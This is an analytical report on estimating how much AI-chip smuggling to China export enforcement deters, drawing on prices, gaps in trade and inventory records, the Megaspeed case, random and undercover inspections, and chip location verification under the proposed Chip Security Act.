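Prices support the lower figure. In late 2025 a B300 server cost only about 18 per cent more in China than in the United States, and CNAS found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not much more expensive than legal ones. If fear had kept most sellers out of the market, buyers should have bid prices up. With the elasticity of −0.5 used earlier, removing an 18 per cent premium would have increased sales by about 9 per cent, to a potential flow of about 716,000. Companies may be more sensitive to price than cocaine users. With an elasticity of −2, the potential flow would be about 916,000, and enforcement would have prevented 28 per cent of it.

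Prices for smuggled chips reflect demand only from people willing to buy them. They leave out the demand of large companies that don't buy because they fear American sanctions or losing their supply from Nvidia. There is some evidence of how much these companies might otherwise have bought.

The best evidence comes from legal sales of the H20, a weaker chip, before the ban in April 2025. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth, equal to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. In one case, a broker arranged an order of 2,400 smuggled H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, $18 billion would have bought 360,000 H100s, more than twice as many chips as Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2024. If fear of enforcement was all that kept H20 buyers from buying smuggled chips, the potential flow would have been at least 1 million chips. That is unlikely. Many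 customers would have bought the H20 anyway, because it had a large memory and, according to ChinaTalk, was arguably better than the H100 at running finished AI models.

When the H20 ban began, some Chinese demand moved to the black market. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips were sold between April and July 2025. Before the ban, Chinese companies had been spending more than $3 billion a quarter on H20s. Deterred buyers could explain part of the difference, but so could companies that had stockpiled H20s, rented chips abroad, bought Chinese chips or bought smuggled chips that nobody noticed.

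Renting is the largest unknown. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). If they would have smuggled all of these chips had smuggling been safe, the potential flow was about 1.7 million. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In its view, Chinese companies prefer these sites to American ones because the US government can gather intelligence more easily on its own soil. That preference suggests they care about being watched, but it isn't evidence that they would have smuggled chips if they couldn't rent them. Renting also gave them working data centres without a broker, so a large part of it probably substituted for smuggling.

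The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates demand from the work China's AI systems do. It estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and similar uses keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so this work requires 431,000. Training new models takes another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20 per cent of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment and arrives at 2.8 million, almost exactly the total it had reached by counting chips.

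The match is less impressive than it looks because the total depends heavily on the share at work. If that share were 30 per cent instead of 20, the total would be 1.9 million, a change larger than Epoch AI's entire estimate of smuggling. The method also measures the work companies do with the chips they have, whereas the potential flow depends on what they would do with more chips.

According to CNAS, the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money. But according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together have about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which limits how many more chips they could buy with that revenue.

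Kessler of BIS told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "very few shipments" of the H200, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). The US and Chinese governments were both restricting the trade, so low sales are not evidence of low demand.

The low prices are the most direct evidence for the period up to the end of 2025, and they suggest that enforcement deterred few brokers. It may have deterred more of the large buyers, but nobody knows how many of them would have smuggled without enforcement. This reasoning does not apply to late 2026, when a B300 server cost several times the American price and unmet demand could have been much larger.

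## Gaps in trade, inventory and data-centre records

A smuggled server usually appears in several records kept by different parties. One country's customs service records its departure, another's records its arrival, and the buyer keeps an inventory. A smuggler may be able to falsify one of these records but not the others, so analysts look for evasion by comparing two records that should agree. Unlike an estimate based on known cases, this comparison doesn't require an assumed detection rate. But smuggling that is missing from both records leaves no gap, and many gaps have innocent causes.

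### Hong Kong's exports and China's imports

The method is best known from a study of import taxes. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared the exports to China that Hong Kong reported for 1998 with the imports from Hong Kong that China reported. They did this separately for 1,663 products, because China taxed some much more heavily than others. They treated Hong Kong's figures as the true ones, since it was the importers in China who could save tax by declaring less. For each product they calculated

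gap = log(exports reported by Hong Kong) − log(imports reported by China)

Each extra percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3 per cent larger. If China taxed one product 10 percentage points more than another, about 25 per cent less of it would appear in the Chinese figures.

The size of the gap could not be used to estimate total evasion, because for the average product it was negative, meaning China reported more imports than Hong Kong reported exports. Chinese customs officers probably recorded some goods from Taiwan and elsewhere as Hong Kong's when they had only passed through. The same tax applied either way, so nobody gained from this mistake and there was no reason for it to be related to the tax rate. The link between gaps and taxes was therefore still good evidence of evasion.

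Many of the missing goods had entered China declared as other products. The gap was larger for products that importers could pass off as something similar with a lower tax. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for this, they found no evidence that importers were under-reporting the total quantity of goods. An analyst who looked only at the highly taxed products would have thought that whole shipments had gone unrecorded. Chip records could be misread in the same way, since the servers that Malaysian officers seized in October 2026 had allegedly been shipped as electronic components.

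In 1996 the gap was 64 per cent higher for the most heavily taxed furniture than for the least taxed furniture of a similar kind. China removed the incentive in 1997 by introducing uniform furniture taxes, and the difference shrank to about 3 per cent. A comparison of all products between 1997 and 1998 gave a similar result, although tax changes explained little of the variation. Comparisons over time are more convincing than a single year's figures because they remove the effect of any lasting peculiarity in a product or in how people count it.

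None of this measures deterrence, because the tax changes altered the reward for evasion and not the risk. Measuring deterrence requires a change in the risk of punishment while the reward stays the same. However, evasion responded little to tax rates when they were low and much more once they passed 34 per cent. This resembles a deterrence threshold, as one would expect if importers faced a fixed punishment that was not worth risking for a small saving.

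### Arms makers' share prices

Illegal arms sales may not appear in any customs record, but investors may know or suspect which companies make them. *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2009) used this to look for companies breaking embargoes. It selected 18 events that suddenly eased or worsened conflicts in eight countries under UN arms embargoes between 1990 and 2005.

An arms maker that obeys an embargo gains nothing when the fighting gets worse, and may lose because peace and the return of legal sales are further away. A company that secretly supplies the embargoed country can expect more orders, so its shares should rise. When the fighting dies down, the effects should reverse.

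DellaVigna and La Ferrara found no significant effect across all the companies. But shares of companies based in countries with high corruption and little transparency about arms sales moved as expected if those companies were breaking embargoes, and this held in 13 of the 18 events. If each event were equally likely to go either way, 13 or more would fit this pattern about 5 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The presumed violations were also more common in conflicts that the UN had investigated more often, and among companies that appeared in more internet stories about embargoes.

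The main objection is that a war can increase legal sales too. If neighbouring countries buy weapons because they feel threatened, their usual suppliers gain without breaking any embargo, and those suppliers might happen to be based in more corrupt countries. Investors can also be wrong about what a company does. The test therefore gives better evidence that a group of companies probably broke embargoes than that any particular company did.

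A share-price study would be difficult to repeat for chips, because the brokers and shell companies have no traded shares. The server makers do, but their share prices react to more than lost sales. Gigabyte's shares fell by nearly 6 per cent on the morning of 30 November 2026, while the Taiwanese market rose, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The company confirmed that day that it had built the rack of banned chips found in Shanghai. Investors may have feared American penalties, losing honest customers or losing sales of servers that had been ending up in China. Whatever the reason, the company's owners lost money over the diversion without any seizure or charge, which could give a manufacturer a motive to check its customers more carefully.

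### Goods that pass through a neighbour

Diversion through a third country should show up in that country's trade data. *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Bohmelt, 2021) found that arms imports rise in countries next to a conflict state under embargo. This is consistent with exporters sending weapons to neighbouring countries to be smuggled across the border, but also with those countries arming themselves against the war next door.

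Trade with Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine allows a sharper comparison, because sanctions covered only some goods. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian Roundabout*, found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose as direct exports to Russia collapsed, and that these three countries also exported more to Russia. Western exports to the three countries rose more for sanctioned goods than for other goods. General growth in the region's trade should have raised both alike, so the difference suggests that sanctioned goods were diverted through these countries to Russia, which is displacement rather than deterrence.

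The equivalent figures for chips are much cruder. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million a year later, with the surge starting in December 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. The United States had just extended its chip controls, so smugglers would have needed a new route, but Chinese companies would also have needed to rent from foreign data centres. Taiwan's export figures would look the same in both cases. Malaysia's onward exports would be more informative if smugglers declared them honestly.

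Some records would differ even without smuggling. American lawmakers were suspicious because Nvidia earned a large share of its revenue in Singapore but delivered few chips there. Singapore and Nvidia replied that many customers use the island as a central billing address, according to the Taipei Times (2025). If so, the difference is not evidence of smuggling, because the revenue figures record who paid and the delivery figures record where the chips went.

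Records of individual companies can point to smuggling much more strongly than a rise in a country's total trade. C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan with labels naming restricted Nvidia chips, and that had also sent similar hardware onwards. Only serial numbers could confirm that the same machines went in and out.

### Megaspeed's missing processors

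The best-known gap in chip-trade records involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under criminal investigation in the United States. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted by Epoch AI. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the imports, unaccounted for.

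At least four innocent explanations could account for some or all of them:

| Explanation | How it could apply to Megaspeed | What would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Servers wait in boxes for months before anyone installs them | A second count, including warehouses, after deliveries have stopped |
| Stock in transit | Some chips arrived after Nvidia's count, or were between sites | The dates of each delivery and each visit |
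| Misclassification or double counting | A server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia counts as two imports | Serial numbers |
| Resale | Another company that may lawfully own the chips bought them | Sales contracts and a visit to the new owner |

Delay is a less plausible explanation for the newest chips. More than half of the imports were from Nvidia's Blackwell line, yet Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres they visited, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Most of the imported Blackwells had arrived more than six months before the article appeared in December 2025. If they were still in the region, tens of thousands must have been in storage or at sites the staff had not seen.

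Nvidia said that it had also inspected warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. An Nvidia official declined to say whether the warehouse stock matched the number of missing chips. In mid-November 2025 the company said the chips were "where they are supposed to be", and a month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. It could have settled the matter by publishing the warehouse totals.

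Megaspeed made most of the purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. An honest company that expected to need permits would have bought early and stored what it could not yet use. Since a smuggler would also have bought early, the timing does not show which kind of buyer Megaspeed was.

Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a summary of a Reuters report, describes 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totalling $13.3 billion. These approvals include customer deposits, loans and amendments to earlier agreements, and some orders may never have led to a delivery, so the $8.7 billion difference between the contracts and Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports is not a measure of missing hardware. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from an Alibaba subsidiary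 for 615 computing systems. The agreement was for computing power from chips in data centres outside China, and the documents do not show any hardware reaching China.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, because of the risk that it would divert chips, according to Raj in *Explained*. Sellers of controlled technology now need a licence to supply Megaspeed and should expect a refusal. The department can list a company because of a risk, so the listing does not establish that the 50,000 chips went to China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and Nvidia is still investigating whether the company smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

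The evidence is firmer for a much smaller number of chips. The rack of 72 chips in Shanghai was in a data centre linked to Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed and left it in August 2025. Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents, and Gigabyte matched them to its shipping records. A match like this rules out most innocent explanations because it traces one machine instead of comparing two totals. It does not show how many other machines took the same route, and Gigabyte would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

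According to The Straits Times, Reuters found records at China's central bank showing that companies linked to Huang had used up to $270 million worth of AI computing equipment to raise money and had listed much of it at the same Shanghai data centre. Smugglers who want a loan have to tell the lender what they own, even if they hide it from everyone else. But they also have a reason to exaggerate, so an inspector would still have to find the equipment.

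### Purchases and the power to run them

Analysts can compare a buyer's purchases with its capacity to use them, even without an inventory. AI chips need a great deal of electricity, so a large order implies a large data centre:

power needed = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of the server and cooling

Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies OBON, of Bangkok, as the Southeast Asian company that allegedly bought $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers. American officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space it would have needed. That figure is plausible, since Epoch AI puts the purchases at about 80,000 chips, which would need 104 megawatts at 1.3 kilowatts each. All the AI data centres running in Thailand together use only a few hundred megawatts, so a site of that size would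 have been hard to overlook.

Nvidia disputes this. A spokesperson called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company also argues that it makes sense for a start-up to buy servers before it has data-centre space, because owning them helps it borrow money and secure that space.

This explanation is reasonable for a new company's first order, because when chips are scarce, a buyer that waits until its building is ready may then have to wait for chips. But it becomes less plausible with every month the servers stay in their boxes. At the late November 2026 rent of $7.19 an hour for a B300, an eight-chip server could earn up to about $1,400 a day, so a company that left 1,000 servers idle for six months would miss out on as much as $250 million. A seller could therefore accept the first order based on a growth plan, but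 ask for proof of a power connection before accepting the next.

The same comparison is less useful for a whole region. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, said he never got "a straight answer" about how Southeast Asia could take so many chips without serving customers in China. The region's data centres did serve Chinese customers, by renting computing power to them. Those rentals explain the chips running in Malaysia or Thailand, but not chips for which there was no data centre.

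Data-centre capacity in China can also exceed the known supply of chips. Bloomberg reported plans for dozens of data centres in western China with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, according to Engadget. The plans are evidence that the operators hoped to get the chips, but they may have built fewer data centres or filled them with Chinese processors.

### Restricted chips in Chinese tenders

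Buying a restricted chip is legal in China, so public institutions there sometimes name the product they want in an official notice. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found Nvidia's A100, H100, A800 and H800 chips in them years after the controls began. A network of 374 companies, including shell companies and commercial intermediaries, took part. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not cut off the Chinese military.

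Chinese records show purchases of restricted chips that should have been rare under American rules. In April 2024 Reuters reported that ten Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained servers with these chips from resellers after the rules tightened in November 2023. Old stock could explain part of the gap. According to Focus Taiwan's *Giga-Byte denies sending servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China*, an industry source replied that distributors could still lawfully resell chips imported before the rules tightened. Reuters acknowledged that it could not tell whether the chips came from such stock.

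The chip model can sometimes show whether a tender refers to old stock that was imported legally. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market and could legally sell them there until late 2023, so a later tender may well refer to old stock. Blackwell chips cannot be old stock, because the United States has never allowed their export to China. Even then, a tender records only what an institution wanted or agreed to buy, and the supplier may not have delivered it.

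Procurement records also miss many purchases. The 56 chips that C4ADS found in university contracts were part of multimillion-dollar orders from suppliers without the usual credentials. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Nvidia chips are often hidden in large orders covering many products and vendors. If fewer notices name restricted chips in 2027, buyers may have bought fewer chips, but they may also have become more discreet.

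### Following a gap through a change in enforcement

A single gap provides no evidence about deterrence, because it contains only goods that somebody shipped. Analysts can learn more from a change in the gap, once they have removed changes unrelated to smuggling.

Suppose a company imports 5,000 chips a month, takes four months to install them and smuggles none. Its total imports will exceed its installed stock by 20,000. If it doubles its monthly imports, the gap will grow to 40,000 over the next four months. If it stops importing, the gap should close within four months. A gap that stays open long after imports have ended needs another explanation.

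Nvidia's decision in June 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed could have provided such a test, but another batch of Blackwells arrived late that year. Shipping records also show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a unit of Gigabyte. An analyst would have to follow each batch separately.

The licence rule of November 2026 offers a larger test, because it covers five countries and leaves others out. Suppose that analysts have removed the innocent explanations and find these numbers of missing chips:

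| Destination | Year before the rule | Year after the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries on the list | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Countries not on the list | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 22,000 | 14,000 |

Total smuggling has fallen by 8,000 chips, which is the most that deterrence could explain. Smuggling in the listed countries has fallen by 16,000 chips, or 80 per cent, but displacement has raised smuggling elsewhere by 8,000.

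Even the 8,000 would include sales that Nvidia had blocked by halting shipments. The charges against Liaw and the others in March 2026 would make a better test, because they gave brokers a reason to fear prison without changing which countries needed a licence. An analyst could compare what new cloud companies in Southeast Asia bought before and after March with the capacity they later built, and see whether the gap shrank.

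The steep rise in black-market prices during 2026 complicates this comparison because it increased the reward for smuggling as the risk grew. If the gap stayed the same, fear of prison might still have deterred some brokers who would otherwise have been tempted by the higher price. Fisman and Wei compared products whose taxes had changed by different amounts. Chip analysts could similarly compare chip models whose prices in China rose quickly with those whose prices rose slowly.

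Smugglers can also learn which records investigators compare. The dummy servers in the Liaw case were an attempt to close an inventory gap, and a broker who has read the indictment might prepare better ones. The gap would then shrink even though smuggling had not fallen. Electricity use is harder to fake, since a warehouse full of non-working servers draws almost no power. An auditor who compared a data centre's electricity bills with the number of chips it claimed to run would notice the mismatch, unless the owner paid for power and wasted it.

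## Random inspections, undercover tests and location reporting

An authority can inspect items chosen at random, or pose as a smuggler and see whether anyone stops it. Because it knows how many items it checked or how many illegal ones it sent, it can estimate the chance of being caught without waiting for smugglers to leave traces in prices, court files or trade records.

### Random checks at American customs

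If random inspections find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the illegal share of shipments. If they find something, they also show how well ordinary inspections work.

Suppose 10,000 shipments pass through a port in a year. Officers open 500 that look suspicious and find 20 illegal ones. They then draw 950 of the other 9,500 by lottery and find 3 more. The lottery covered a tenth of the unsuspicious shipments, so about 30 of those were probably illegal, and the port had about 50 illegal shipments in all:

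violation rate = 50 / 10,000 = 0.5 per cent

catch rate of the targeted checks = 20 / 50 = 40 per cent

With only three finds, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 76 per cent. No one has even that rough an estimate for chips.

The US Customs Service compared random and targeted inspections of arriving travellers in this way, in a programme called COMPEX. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) found that inspectors did not always follow the guidance on choosing the sample or inspect as thoroughly as the rules required. Violations seem more common than they are if an officer adds a nervous-looking traveller to the random sample, and rarer if the officer only glances at the luggage. Cursory inspections of the random sample also make the targeted checks seem more effective than they are. If officers at the imaginary port recognised only half of the illegal shipments they opened, there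 were really about 100 illegal shipments and the targeted checks caught 20 per cent of them.

For cargo, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency now in charge, has a programme called Compliance Measurement. CBP says it groups imports by security risk, workload, past compliance and other factors, draws a random sample from each group and weights the results to represent all imports. The weighting is necessary because officers usually inspect a larger share of the imports in risky groups. Suppose officers open 300 of 1,000 shipments from new importers and find 6 violations, and open 300 of 9,000 from established importers and find 1. Violations make up 1.2 per cent of the shipments they opened. Weighting the results gives an estimate of about 20 violations among the new importers and 30 among the established ones, or 0.5 per cent of all shipments.

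The agency also tracks its interception rate for people who commit major violations when driving across the land border. FreightWaves' *GAO critical of “outdated” inspection practices at U.S. ports* reports that congressional auditors asked the agency to set a new target for that rate and to analyse the results of its undercover tests regularly.

These programmes cover people and goods coming into the United States. Similar checks on outgoing shipments would reveal little about chips diverted only after delivery. To detect that diversion, inspectors would have to choose randomly from servers that buyers have already received.

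### Undercover purchases and exports

In *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, Kutz (2009) told Congress about an undercover test that its audit office, GAO, had run over the previous year. Investigators set up a front company with invented staff and rented mailboxes, and tried to obtain 12 types of sensitive item from American manufacturers and distributors. Seven were dual-use (with both civilian and military uses) and five were military.

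The investigators bought ten of the 12 items and borrowed another, a special-forces radio, from a distributor who also offered the undercover investigator a job. They didn't buy the last item, an oscilloscope costing over $7,500, but the seller confirmed that the sale would have gone through. They paid $735 for a high-voltage switch that can detonate a nuclear weapon, and the manufacturer quoted a price for up to 100 more. The seller of an F-16 engine computer checked public records on the fictitious buyer and noticed nothing wrong.

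All these sales were legal because the export rules did not require sellers to investigate domestic customers. The purchases therefore tested the sellers' voluntary checks.

To test export enforcement, the investigators made non-working dummies of some items with the manufacturers' help and sent them by commercial parcel to a country that smugglers often use as a stopover. Police there confirmed that nobody had opened the parcels on the way, and US customs had inspected none of them.

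Kutz names two items that got through, a gyro chip for guiding missiles and an accelerometer, but doesn't say how many parcels were sent in total. If there were only two, the true interception rate could still be as high as 78 per cent, because at that rate two parcels would both get through about one time in 20. The lowest deterrence threshold in the Peru study for smugglers who have never been in prison is 5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the interception rate was below that, the investigators would have had to send at least 59 parcels and have none intercepted.

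The officials' reaction is better evidence than the parcels. The officials were not surprised, and several agencies said they had no practical way to consistently identify controlled goods in a package that did not look suspicious.

Even a test with 59 parcels would not have shown how many real smugglers there are. Real smugglers also face risks that the investigators didn't, such as a partner who becomes an informant or a customer under surveillance, so their chance of punishment could be much higher than the test suggests. In fiscal year 2008, prosecutors charged more than 145 defendants with export-control violations. The test ended at the stopover country and was not designed to measure that country's own controls.

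An agency could begin a similar test for chips by placing 60 orders for servers through front companies and counting how many sellers refuse. That would measure how often sellers catch orders like those from the two Thai companies, which now become public only when prosecutors describe them.

Authorities can also plant trackers in real shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion. This is a good way to build a case, but it can't give the diversion rate for chips in general, because the authorities chose the shipments for their risk. A few hundred trackers in randomly chosen shipments could give that rate, provided that smugglers did not find them.

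### End-use checks and what they miss

BIS made 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, and it had 25 enforcement officials overseas when it asked for more in 2026. If those officials did all the checks, each would do about 60 a year, on top of other work. The 1,509 checks cover everything BIS controls, so fewer must have been on AI chips.

BIS looks for possible diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and the results of earlier checks, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The sites BIS picks from these leads are not a random sample.

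Inspecting sites at random requires a list to draw from, but chips often change hands several times after export. CNAS has recommended that companies notify BIS of every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. The recommendation was meant to help investigators trace chips, but the notifications would also provide a list to sample from. That list would omit chips that someone bought in the United States and exported secretly.

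A random visit is useless if the inspector can't recognise what is wrong. In the Supermicro case, inspectors allegedly counted 2,107 non-working substitute servers. If the allegation is true, the check had a sensitivity of zero for the missing servers, because the inspectors identified none of them as missing.

An agency can measure sensitivity much as GAO tested the border. It could work with a data centre to replace 20 servers with dummies, then send inspectors who don't know about the test. If they spot 15, the sensitivity is about 75 per cent, with a plausible range of 51 to 91 per cent. This probably overestimates sensitivity, because smugglers may prepare their substitutes better than the agency does, but without a test inspectors have no basis for any estimate.

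### How a chip can prove where it is

Modern AI chips can identify themselves with a secret key stored on the chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how this could help locate them. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a signed reply. The signature shows which chip replied, and the response time limits how far away the chip can be.

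No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, then

maximum distance = 300 km × t / 2

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space and seldom take the shortest route, so the chip is probably much closer than 750 kilometres. Using several landmarks can narrow the area further.

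A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one, since a busy network can delay a signal from the next building. Response times can therefore show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not that it has gone to China.

The method also depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences between them instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100 per cent of the chips in small tests.

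AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that satellite positioning signals can be forged and often can't penetrate data-centre walls. CSET compared five kinds of method and judged that only physical inspections and response times were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than response times in any of them. CSET still recommends some inspections, especially to follow up a suspicious result.

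CSET says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software that can do some of this. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free service that customers install to monitor the condition of their chips. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the service estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs.

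On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips so far. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites. The company gave no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

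The 100,000 chips are weak evidence about smuggling, because customers installed the tool voluntarily and smugglers had no reason to. The new requirement should reduce this problem, but a broker could avoid the requirement by buying through a company that isn't a neocloud. The tool is meant to confirm chips' locations when BIS audits a customer. It does not send its data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

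The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location of advanced chips abroad, or of monitoring stocks of them, that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, notes that Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though it had not by early December.

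How much it achieves will depend on the method the department chooses. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists site inspections, sworn company statements and signals from the chips as possibilities. A sworn statement would do little against a buyer who has already signed a false end-user certificate.

The version that a House committee passed in March also allowed "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a dishonest owner who knows the date can hide violations beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. It also applies to measurement, because a random sample loses most of its value if every site has a month to prepare. The March version also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the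 requirement, so compulsory checks might not begin until late 2027.

### What silence proves

A chip that does not reply could be in China, cut off from the internet, but it could also be in a box, switched off, broken or behind a strict firewall. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), acknowledges that response times provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. According to Huang, that can last for months.

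Persistent silence is much stronger evidence of smuggling than a single missed reply. Suppose smugglers have taken 200 of 10,000 exported chips. None of the 200 reply, and neither do 10 per cent of the honestly owned chips. Of the 1,180 silent chips, 17 per cent are smuggled, compared with 2 per cent of all exported chips. That justifies a phone call or a visit but not an accusation. If, six months later, owners have connected all but 1 per cent of the honest chips, 298 chips are still silent and 67 per cent of those are smuggled.

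A quick reply shows only where a chip is at that moment. The chip could be moved the following week, so the checks have to be frequent. The reply also does not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious objection to using location checks against remote access, but it matters less for smuggling, where the chip's location is the offence.

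### Privacy, security and cost

Customers may not want a supplier or a government to know where their data centres are and how many chips each contains. A response-time check needs only a chip's identity and a few signals. Fleet Intelligence collects more because it also monitors how well the chips are working. A customer could reasonably accept the response-time check but object to Fleet Intelligence.

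The security worry is that an attacker might use any channel into a chip. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors", which the company denies having. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), subtitled "Building an Attack Surface", argues that attaching the Chip Security Act to the defence bill has inhibited debate about the act.

Supporters of the bill reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that it explicitly forbids kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely. But the passage they quote says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring a kill switch, which would not stop a company from adding one.

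The semiconductor industry's trade association told Congress in a March 2026 letter that the requirements were untested and potentially unfeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could certainly meet the requirements. Infobae reports that Nvidia neither confirmed this nor responded to questions. Nvidia's announcement eight months after the letter makes it hard to argue that the requirements are unfeasible, at least for newer chips.

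IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a location-checking system based on response times would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Delays to honest customers could cost far more. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that properly vetted customers there already faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November rule. But he said he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval, so location checks might save some buyers time.

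### How many chips to verify

Suppose BIS has a complete list of exported chips and wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent are missing from their declared sites. It draws chips by lottery and verifies each one, by response time or by a visit. The rule of three puts the sample at about 300 chips, or 600 if a check recognises only half of the missing ones. If BIS finds one missing chip, it can still reach the same conclusion with a larger sample, as long as it planned for that size from the start. The exact numbers are:

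| Sensitivity of the check | Chips to verify if none turns out to be missing | Chips to verify if one does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 299 | 473 |
| 50% | 598 | 947 |

These numbers are almost the same for a list of 50,000 chips and one of 5 million. The smallest, 299, is about a fifth of the end-use checks that BIS made in 2023, so BIS could carry out this design even without location reporting.

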